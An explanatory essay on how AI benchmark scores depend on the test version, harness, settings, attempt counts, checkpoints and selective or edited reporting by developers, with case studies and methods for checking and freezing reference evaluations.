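# Keeping a benchmark fixed when developers choose which version to report

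## What a benchmark version is and who controls it

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), which graded 24 benchmarks for quality, uses a definition under which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once researchers have adopted them as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". If two laboratories run different tests under the same name, a reader learns little from comparing their scores.

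Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different test setups. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently and collects results from others, looked at how people run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The questions and answers are the same everywhere, but four popular software libraries each use a different prompt to present them to the model. The default temperature (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is) also varies. It is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

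A benchmark version is one exact combination of tasks, scoring rules, harness and run settings. The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. The body that maintains a benchmark and decides on its versions is its administrator. Administrators tend to define a version by its purpose. In *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning in power grid protection, the version identifies everything that determines whether two scores are comparable. Changing the task labels, the metric or the data split requires a new version, while adding a grid or baseline may leave existing results valid. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, has to include more in a version because its tasks run on websites and inside an operating system. Each release fixes the task set, website code, benchmark code and system images, and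 the benchmark's makers want results compared only within a release.

Neither label specifies how much reasoning the model may use or how many attempts it gets. An administrator's version number usually covers the parts the administrator controls, and whoever runs the test chooses the rest.

### How each part can move a score

In an invented task, a folder holds thirty invoices and a bank statement, and the model must work out which invoices remained unpaid on 31 March and give the total owed. The right answer is 4,310 euros. A model attempts the task twenty times and gets the total right in twelve, so it scores 60 per cent. The model stays the same in what follows, and each change is made separately to this original setup, with its score of 60 per cent.

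The task wording does not make clear whether an invoice paid on 31 March counts as unpaid. In four of the eight failures, the model had taken the other reading. The administrator adds a sentence to clarify this, and the score rises to 80 per cent.

Changing the scoring rule can change the score as much, even if the task stays the same. Suppose the original rule accepts the number in any format, and a new one accepts only the digits "4310". Three correct answers that read "4,310 euros" now fail, and the score drops to 45. A rule that gives half a point for the right list of invoices with the wrong sum would raise the score.

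The harness matters because a model can only work with the input it receives. If the software cuts off long documents, the last page of the bank statement may go missing, and the model will then fail nearly every time, however good its arithmetic. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the test from end to end, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets the model use tools and act in steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* acknowledges that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. When *ClawProBench* (2026) changed only the harness, scores moved by amounts that differed from model to model.

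Run settings include the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools and the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it answers. If each attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Anthropic describes these measures under the names pass@k and pass^k, and considers the first useful where one good solution is enough and the second where customers expect the same result every time. The effects of the other settings are harder to calculate. A ten-minute limit fails runs that would have succeeded with more time, a spreadsheet tool prevents addition errors, and more reasoning effort generally helps, at a higher cost.

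Some tasks have no answer that a program can check. If the model must also write a polite reminder to each debtor, the administrator may use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. If the administrator then switches to a judge that treats a missing due date as a serious fault, five of the twelve passing runs may fail, which lowers the pass rate to 35 per cent.

All this assumes that the tested model is the same, which also needs checking. A checkpoint is one saved state of a model. It is not part of the benchmark version, but a score is not fully identified without it. The checkpoint that a developer tests may differ from the model that the public can use, and even one checkpoint can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators record the model version and the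 hosting provider alongside the code and the settings. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government AI bodies.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable. It treats prompts and settings differently, because the right choice depends on the question. To find out what a model can do at its best, an evaluator may have to fit them to that model. This gives developers a legitimate reason to depart from the standard settings, but a developer that only wanted a higher score would give the same reason.

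### Three powers over one score

Controlling a benchmark can mean deciding what the test contains, which version of it to run, or which result to make public. People who argue about whether a benchmark is "independent" often have only one of these powers in mind.

The administrator is responsible for editing the test. This is the most visible power, because a changed task or answer key affects everyone who runs the benchmark afterwards.

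A developer can choose which version of a benchmark to report without editing the benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Nothing suggests another motive, but the 477 problems are still a different version of the benchmark. Sometimes evaluators can't avoid choosing a version. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which rebuilt a number of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that a benchmark's documentation and released code can be incomplete or disagree. The paper rightly treats the settings its team had to fill in as the team's own choices, which another careful evaluator might have made differently.

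Choosing which result to publish is the least visible of the powers. A developer that runs the invoice task under several settings gets several real scores and can publish the best. Scores also vary by chance when the settings stay the same. If each run has twenty tries and the true success rate is 60 per cent, about one run in four will score below 50 or above 70 per cent, and the best of five runs will average roughly 73. None of these scores is falsified, but a reader who sees only the best one can't tell that it was selected.

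The table gives the usual arrangement, though contracts and house rules can shift any cell of it.

| | A developer tests its own model | An outside body tests the model | A consortium runs the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editing the test** | The administrator of a public benchmark; the developer, if the test is in-house | The outside body, if it wrote the test; otherwise that test's administrator | The consortium, under its own rules |
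| **Choosing which version to run** | The developer | The outside body, within the access that the developer grants | The consortium, except where its rules leave a setting to the developer |
| **Choosing which result to publish** | The developer | The outside body, unless an access agreement gives the developer a say | The consortium, unless its rules let a developer withdraw a result |

The left-hand column is the worrying one, because the party with a stake in the score holds two of the powers, and all three when the test is in-house. The middle column has less of this conflict of interest. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026 on a programme in which the US standards agency NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring, and developers submit models, which are tested on datasets that NIST keeps out of training. Developers in such a scheme still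 choose which model to submit.

MLCommons, an industry and research body that maintains benchmarks, is the obvious example for the consortium column. Members of its science working group helped shape the formal notation in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), which makes the version or timestamp part of a benchmark's specification, along with the datasets, tasks and metrics. Anyone who follows the notation must at least state which version a result belongs to.

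Real arrangements can fit more than one column. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with a centre at NIST. Scale then evaluated about thirty models on it. Readers can't infer from the phrase "government partnership" that a government body holds all three powers. There is also little settled practice to rely on. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

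### What a reference evaluation is for

A reference evaluation is a test that its administrator keeps unchanged so that people can compare results from different dates and developers. It need not be the newest or hardest test, and the administrator can run it alongside others that change every few months. It has three uses, and the invoice task shows how each goes wrong without it.

One use of benchmark scores is to follow trends. Suppose the model from the example scored 60 in spring on the old wording, and its successor scores 75 in autumn on the clarified wording. The successor is worse, because the old model would have scored 80 on the clarified wording, but a chart of the two reported scores shows progress.

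Comparisons between developers fail in much the same way. A company that counts a success if any of three attempts succeeds reports 94 for this model, while a competitor that counts only single attempts reports 70 for a better model.

A developer may also set a safety threshold, promising to add safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of some dangerous ability. Reuel and colleagues list Article 51 of the EU AI Act among the policy initiatives that use benchmarks. If the threshold is 50, the model that scores 60 under the lenient scoring rule needs the safeguards, but the same model scores 45 under the strict rule and does not. Here the developer gains from a low score, so an administrator who watches only for inflated results will miss the problem.

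### Revising the method and revising the data

Statistical offices have dealt with changing measures for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they distinguish two kinds of revision that the phrase "updated scores" does not separate. A data revision corrects a figure using fuller data and the same method. A methodology revision changes how the figure is calculated. The Belgian statistical office Statbel's *Revision policy* describes data revisions as planned in advance and generally monthly, quarterly or yearly, and methodology revisions as less common and liable to break a time series.

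The US consumer price index supplies both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes several versions of it side by side. One of them, the chained index, needs data on what people actually bought, and those data come in late. According to *Consumer Price Index*, a page of the bureau's methods handbook, the bureau therefore issues a preliminary figure and then makes three quarterly data revisions, the last of them 10 to 12 months after the first figure. The headline index is normally final when it comes out, because pensions, tax brackets and private contracts depend on it and every later change would cost somebody money.

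But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has changed the method for the headline index. Starting with the figures for January 1999, it used a geometric mean for the parts that make up about 61 per cent of the index, and it gave the likely effect in the title of *New CPI estimator expected to lower inflation rate by 0.2 percent* (1999). Suppose one kind of apple doubles in price from one dollar to two, while another stays at one dollar. The ordinary average price rises by 50 per cent, but the geometric mean rises from 1 to √2, or about 41 per cent. The Bureau explains that it made the switch because shoppers substitute to a modest extent when relative prices change, which is a good reason, but the switch also lowered measured inflation without any price falling.

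The Bureau of Labor Statistics recomputed the index for 1978 to 1998 with its latest methods and got an average rise of 4.28 per cent a year, compared with the 4.73 per cent it had published. Over twenty years that gap compounds to about 9 per cent of the price level. The agency released the recomputed figures as a separate research series and left the official history unchanged.

Both terms also apply to benchmarks. If OpenAI had later run the 23 missing problems and restated its score, that would have been a data revision. A new scoring rule or judge model is a methodology revision. Corrections of simple mistakes are harder to classify. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts them as "unscheduled" revisions, separate from routine revisions and from major changes it announces beforehand. Correcting a wrong answer key changes how every later answer is scored, so it is a methodology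 revision for anyone comparing models scored before and after the correction, even though the wrong key seems like a simple mistake.

### Why neither freezing nor free editing is enough

If an administrator never changes a benchmark, scores stay comparable for a while, but the test can become less informative each year. Known errors stay in, so models would still be marked wrong for a sensible reading of the ambiguous invoice task. Answers leak into training data, and scores then partly reflect memory. Models also improve until their scores cluster near the maximum, which evaluators call saturation, and the test no longer distinguishes one strong model from another.

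So the administrator needs some power to edit, but someone could also want that power for the wrong reasons. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) tries to keep the target stable by forbidding any later enrichment or curation of a benchmark's dataset "unless otherwise specified". The exception is understandable, but it lets whoever does the specifying decide which changes are allowed.

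Edits to a benchmark can be biased even when everyone acts in good faith. Developers who want a high score study their model's failures closely, so they will find and report tasks where a faulty answer key marks a correct answer wrong. They have little reason to look for tasks where a faulty key marks a wrong answer right. An administrator who accepts only well-founded complaints may therefore make corrections that are each justified and still end up with a test that favours the developer who complained most.

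## Checking which version a developer has reported

A careful reader can work out many of a developer's choices about a published score from the launch post, its footnotes, the system card (the technical and safety document released with a new model) and old copies of all three.

The procedure is to take one score at a time and answer these questions, writing "not stated" wherever the developer gives no answer:

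1. How many of the benchmark's tasks does the score cover, and from which edition of the dataset do they come?
2. Which harness and tools did the model have, and whose servers ran it?
3. What were the reasoning effort, the time limit and the other settings?
4. How many attempts did the model get, and did the developer average them, take a majority vote or count any success?
5. Which checkpoint took the test, and can the public use it?
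6. How many runs or variants did the developer choose from?
7. Has the published number changed since it first appeared?

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in September 2026, scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. The label on that row gives the benchmark release (v2026.08.08), the subset (tasks that work without internet access) and the scoring rule (partial credit). In a general note at the foot of the post, OpenAI adds that every score is the highest at any reasoning effort, and that it ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, the interface that outside software uses to call a model. This score is fairly well documented, but the number of attempts and the effort level that produced it are both still "not stated".

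### The task subset

Developers regularly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in launch posts until OpenAI abandoned it, but they kept changing how they ran it. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, dropped the planning tool and switched reasoning off. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Mythos and Opus 4.7 it went back to five, at maximum effort. OpenAI used the same 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards, while Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set. A chart of these scores would reflect changes in the test as well as progress in the models.

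The effect of the missing tasks has a limit that anyone can calculate. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and a developer reports a score s on m of them. The model solved s × m tasks, and nobody knows how it would have done on the other N − m. If it had failed them all, its score on the full set would be

sm / N

and if it had solved them all, the score would be

(sm + N − m) / N.

A score of 75 per cent on 477 tasks corresponds to 357.75 solved tasks (an average over several runs need not be a whole number). On the full 500 tasks, the score would be at least 71.6 per cent, if all 23 missing tasks were failed, and at most 76.2 per cent, if all were solved. The same 75 per cent on 489 tasks would give a range of 73.4 to 75.6 per cent. The width of the range is always (N − m)/N, where N is the full number of tasks and m is the number scored, so for a given N it depends only on how many tasks are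 missing.

A competitor with 74 per cent on all 500 tasks could therefore be ahead of or behind the model with 75 per cent on 477. These are worst-case bounds. If the 23 missing tasks resembled the rest, the full score would be close to 75 as well, but tasks that break a developer's infrastructure may well be unusual in other ways. The bounds cover only the missing tasks, and no comparable formula gives bounds for the effect of a new tool.

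When a developer does not state the number of tasks, a reader can sometimes work it out from the percentages. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI administers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Astra post reports Tier 4 scores of 97.6 per cent for Astra, 87.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2 for Claude Opus 5. These scores match 40, 36 and 30 problems solved out of 41. If each model made one pass and each problem counts as solved or unsolved, 41 is the only total below 82 that gives both 97.6 and 87.8. One problem is then worth 2.4 points, so a gap of three points amounts to about one problem.

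### The edition of the dataset

An earlier dispute about OpenAI's o3 also involved FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented the model with a score of 25.2 per cent, as the news site The Decoder reported. Most rival models scored around 2 per cent at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3 to the public, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 per cent.

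The two tests differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reproduces a passage from Epoch that contrasts a November 2024 edition of 180 problems with a February 2025 edition of 290. Computing power also differed. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 passed 25 per cent in "aggressive test-time compute settings". The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public o3 was a different model and that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested.

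The subset bound helps to sort these explanations. A score of 25.2 per cent on 180 problems is about 45 solved. If all 180 were also in the larger edition, o3 would score between 15 and 16 per cent on it even if it solved none of the 110 added problems. That is still well above 10 per cent so, assuming the 180 were kept, the new edition can't explain the whole gap, and the compute settings or the change of model must have contributed.

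OpenAI had published a lower-bound score in December that matched Epoch's, Dataconomy noted, but people remembered the 25 per cent. The episode looked worse because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch still published the lower score despite OpenAI's sponsorship.

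### Harness, settings and access

When Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Readers who don't know which scaffolds were used in a comparison should be cautious about interpreting gaps smaller than these, at least on tests where the model acts in several steps.

The harness matters much less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. The test has only 198 questions, so a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch did not find the differences statistically significant. Epoch also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores matched those of independent runs.

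A model's score can also depend on which provider the evaluator uses to access it. This mostly affects open models, which many companies host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's results for one such model, GLM-4.6, on GPQA-Diamond across 15 providers. The best scores were around 80 per cent and the worst below 40. Some providers lowered the score by cutting answers off early, returning nothing or refusing requests that came too quickly. With gpt-oss, one provider never received the setting for reasoning effort, so all three effort levels performed the same. Epoch counted errors as wrong answers in this test after three retries, which it does not normally do for the scores on its own site, so a patient evaluator would see smaller differences. But an evaluator hurrying to test a new model on launch day could easily publish a score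 that reflects problems with the provider.

The settings can differ even within one row of a table. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models, which it says had little effect. The Claude Fable scores in the same row come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI disclosed both facts in footnotes, so readers have to check those too.

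Developers also take many of their rivals' scores from published results. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the launch tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within one week and found whole blocks of numbers repeated across them. He accepts quoting a public result if the conditions are the same, but objects that the new model may get a fresh run with the newest harness and the highest effort while its competitors appear with older or lower-effort results.

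The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much borrowed scores can differ from newly run ones. On OSWorld 2.0, it scores 75.4 per cent in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3 in Meta's, as Marie found, and 70.2 in OpenAI's. An OpenAI footnote explains part of the difference. OpenAI used the offline subset and the official settings for Claude, whereas Anthropic's system card described modified tasks and modified grading. The gap is larger on AutomationBench, where Opus 5 scores 26.9 per cent in Anthropic's table and 50.3 in Meta's. A reader checking a borrowed score therefore has to find out who ran the test and repeat the checks on that test.

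### The number of attempts

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. It is a useful example here because OpenAI published two figures for each model. Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 per cent in a single attempt and 68.7 per cent within four.

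A reader who has only one of the two figures can't calculate the other from it. If Sol had a 55.9 per cent chance of solving each task and its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in four attempts 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.441⁴). Its actual figure was 68.7 per cent, presumably because Sol solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The formula from the invoice example works for one task with a known success rate, but not for an average over tasks with different success rates.

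Majority voting is another way to use several attempts. For AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI let o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. It used eight answers per question for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and added tools. Each method can be reasonable, but because they differ, a trend line through the three scores would mean little.

Averaging several runs makes a score steadier without raising it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the average of 25 has one of 0.2. Anthropic's 25-run figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore more precise than the five-run figures on either side of it.

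Readers can sometimes work out the number of runs from the score. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, contains 20 software flaws from June to August 2026, and Sol scored 5.5 per cent on it. If each task is either passed or failed, one pass over 20 tasks can only produce a multiple of 5 per cent, so OpenAI must have averaged at least ten passes to get 5.5 per cent.

### The checkpoint

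In April 2025 Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site (also known as Chatbot Arena) where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April that the standard version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, but cautioned that the differences between models on the site are often marginal.

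LMArena responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it released more than 2,000 of the votes and wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. It also changed its policies. In partial defence of Meta, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised versions and that the entry's name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", included the word "Experimental". But Meta gave no notice that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

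A reader can check the version in about a minute by comparing the full model name on the leaderboard or in the footnote with the name on the download page or in the API. An extra word such as "experimental", "preview" or "high" is a reason to ask whether the two models are the same. A match is less informative than a mismatch, because a developer can change a model without renaming it.

### The best of several runs

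A reader can calculate how much a developer gains on average by publishing the best of several runs. If the runs' scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of k runs scores μ + cσ on average, where c depends only on k. For two runs, c is 1/√π, or about 0.56. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point, the expected gains are as follows.

| Runs to choose from | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
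|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in points | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The first few runs bring most of the gain. Scores in launch tables often differ by less than a point and a half. The DeepSWE coding scores that Marie collected were 73.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1 for Astra and 75.4 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and a single developer could have changed that order by choosing which of ten runs to report.

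There has been a public argument about whether this happens on LMArena and how much it matters there. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes with data scraped from the site, and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to Llama 4. A provider could test variants in private and let only the best appear on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which they disclosed. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but Cohere also submits models to LMArena and so had an interest in the outcome.

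To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of a Cohere model twice, without telling LMArena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They then submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena correctly points out that the confidence intervals for the identical checkpoints overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. The intervals are roughly 21 points either way, and if they are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11. Two identical entries would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a provider exploits this noise when it publishes the higher of two scores, so LMArena's point does not refute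 the paper's.

The main disagreement is about the size of the gain. In the body of the paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although their summary still gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. LMArena objected that they had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above lets us compare these claims by the standard deviation each one implies, which is about 5 points for an 11-point gain from 50 tests, about 27 for a 50-point gain from 20 variants, and about 65 for a 100-point gain from 10.

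A spread of 5 points is plausible for identical models with plenty of votes, but 27 would require real differences between the variants. Differences that large may exist, since the two variants of Cohere's larger model were 38 points apart, though one pair is weak evidence. Gains from noise fade as new votes arrive, as LMArena argued, but gains from real differences remain. LMArena regards the latter as legitimate because helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is a fair reply if the developer then releases the winning variant, which Meta had not done with Maverick.

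They also disagreed about the rules. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants while there was capacity. The researchers wanted every submitted score published permanently and a cap on private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena planned that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, its score would be marked "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. The cap and the permanent record would be more useful to a reader judging a score, because they reveal k.

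Outside LMArena, developers rarely disclose k. OpenAI's note that its scores are "the maximum at any effort" is at least a partial disclosure. More effort usually helps, so most of the gain from reporting the maximum is probably real, but some of it can come from lucky runs.

### The publication history

A score can also change after the developer has published it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's Astra post that the Internet Archive saved on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down and then republished it. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., and the fifth, from 3:11, had the same numbers, but in the sixth, from 5:20, the hallucination rate and four other metrics had changed. OpenAI kept editing the post the next day.

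The table combines Forlini's figures with a copy of OpenAI's post from 5 September. All values are percentages, and a lower hallucination rate is better.

| Score | Earlier value | Changed to | Copy of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 |
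| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5, then 83 | 83.0 |
| Internal ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding), Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

For a few hours, while many people were first reading the post, the edits made Astra look better on two of the most noticeable comparisons. They halved its reported hallucination rate and doubled its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics from about 10 points to about 20. Fable 5.1's mathematics score dropped from 87.8 to 78, which means it lost credit for four of the 41 problems.

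By 5 September, five of the eight values had returned to their original figures. Of the three changes that lasted, two favoured Anthropic, by 1.5 and 1.9 points on the healthcare test HealthBench Professional, and the third favoured Astra by 0.2. Anyone who compared only the first copy with the 5 September copy would conclude that OpenAI had made small corrections, mostly to its rival's benefit. A reader who compared the first copy only with the 5:20 copy would have found the hallucination rate halved and might have drawn a much harsher conclusion.

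OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available model performs. It also said that it took the post down for reasons unrelated to the benchmarks. Noise could easily explain the change from 57.7 to 57.9. It is a weaker explanation for why the score of a rival model, Fable 5.1, fell by four problems and then recovered, because rerunning Astra would not change Fable's score. A switch between two sources for the Fable score would explain this better, but OpenAI did not mention one.

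OpenAI's explanations for the ExploitBench figure are also hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might restore Sol's 5.5 per cent because the 11.5 reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In the footnote of 5 September, it described the 5.5 as an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face, and gave 11.5 as the score when the model hit fewer limits. The table still lists 5.5. Astra, the new model, scored 39.0, which is about seven times 5.5 but a little over three times 11.5.

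Reported scores can also change before publication. In a draft that OpenAI gave to journalists under embargo, Astra scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. The post now lists 99.9 per cent. That result depends on a more powerful harness than the standard one, with which Astra scored 63 per cent.

### How to save and compare the documents

The Astra case depended on someone saving the page early. A reader who wants to repeat the exercise should send the launch post to a public archive as soon as it appears and keep a private copy. The public copy has a timestamp from a third party, and the private one survives if the archive removes the page. Hourly copies on the first day and daily copies for a week would have caught the changes described above. Two copies show only that an edit happened between them. The change to Astra's hallucination rate, for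 example, happened between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m., and nobody outside OpenAI can narrow that down.

Comparing whole pages turns up many irrelevant differences in layout. Comparison is easier if each copy is first turned into a list with one line per score. Each line gives the benchmark's full label, the model, the value, the text of any footnote and the time of the copy. A spreadsheet or a simple script can then find the lines that differ. The footnotes belong in the list because a developer may use one to change what a number means without changing the number, or to explain why the number in the table is the wrong one to use.

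Translations are worth saving because they may not change at the same time as the original. A copy of the Dutch edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* from 10 September has a different academic table from the English copy of 5 September. The Dutch table compares Astra with Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of 3.8 Flash, and gives Claude Opus 5 a GPQA-Diamond score of 93.2 per cent instead of 93.7. It could be an older draft that nobody updated or a newer one that had not yet reached the English page, and someone would have to ask the developer to find out which.

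Quotations in other people's articles can also fill a gap. On 5 September, Marie quoted the Terminal-Bench row of the Astra post as 42.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 52.3 for Opus 5, but the copy of OpenAI's post from the same date has 44.5 and 52.6. OpenAI probably edited that row too, although a quotation is weaker evidence than an archived page because the writer may have misquoted it.

System cards need the same treatment, even when the developer keeps a record of changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log, which is good practice. The 5 September copy of the launch post had none. In the system card's entry for 22 September, OpenAI reports that it revised Astra's HealthBench values because the earlier tests were misconfigured. The entry gives neither the old values nor the new ones, so only a reader with an earlier copy can tell how large the correction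 was.

Two system cards can give different scores for a model of the same name even if nobody edited either card, so the reader should check whether the developer reran the older model before treating a difference as an edit. OpenAI warns that comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable because graders, datasets and policies have changed.

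### Difference and intent

Each of these checks can show that two numbers differ, and often that they came from different versions of the test, but the documents rarely establish why the developer chose one version over another. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late updates did not surprise him because checkpoints, settings and graders are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They noted that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that better numbers help its marketing. They also found that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items its hallucination test contained, so outsiders cannot calculate how much noise to expect in the results.

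A pattern over many releases would be better evidence than a single edit. If a developer's corrections were as likely to hurt its own model as to help it, the chance of eight independent corrections all helping would be 1 in 256. Astra's three lasting changes are far too few for such a test, and they didn't all help its model. Even a record of mostly favourable corrections could arise without any intent to mislead, because staff look for a bug when a score is disappointing but tend to publish a pleasing one.

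Direct evidence of a developer's intent usually has to come from insiders. Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, who had been its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. Comparing model names in April 2025 had already shown that the scored model and the released model were different. That was enough for readers to discount the score of 1417, but they needed evidence like LeCun's account before accusing anyone of deception.

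An evaluator who finds a discrepancy should therefore describe it without assuming a motive. The developer can check and answer a finding such as "The published score covers 477 of 500 tasks, and the full-set score lies between 71.6 and 76.2 per cent." Writing "The developer left out 23 tasks to raise its score" requires evidence about those tasks and the people who left them out, and in OpenAI's case the only reason on record is trouble with its infrastructure.

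## Freezing a reference evaluation and proving it has not changed

Even if a developer reports exactly which version of a benchmark it ran, its score is comparable with older ones only if that version has stayed the same. An administrator can't ensure this just by leaving the task files unchanged, because the software, websites and models that the test relies on may keep changing.

### What to freeze

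The table starts with the administrator's own files and ends with the choices the tester has to make. A container or machine image is a packaged copy of the software environment a test runs in.

| Part | How it drifts if left alone | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | Someone corrects, adds or deletes tasks under the same name | An exact copy, and the number of tasks |
| Answers | Someone edits the key, or the right answer changes with time, like an exchange rate | The key, and the date for which it holds |
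| Scoring code | A new release of a software library rounds or sorts differently | The code, and the exact version of every library |
| Harness | Its programmers improve the prompts, the tools and the handling of errors | The code, prompts and tool descriptions |
| Container or machine image | A rebuild installs newer packages | The finished image as well as the instructions for building it |
| Network content | Pages change or disappear, or someone posts the answers | Self-hosted or stored pages |
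| Judge model | The provider updates or withdraws it | The model's weights if they are public, the grading prompt, and a set of graded answers |
| Run settings | Defaults change, and an old limit affects new models differently | Every setting, including those left at the default |

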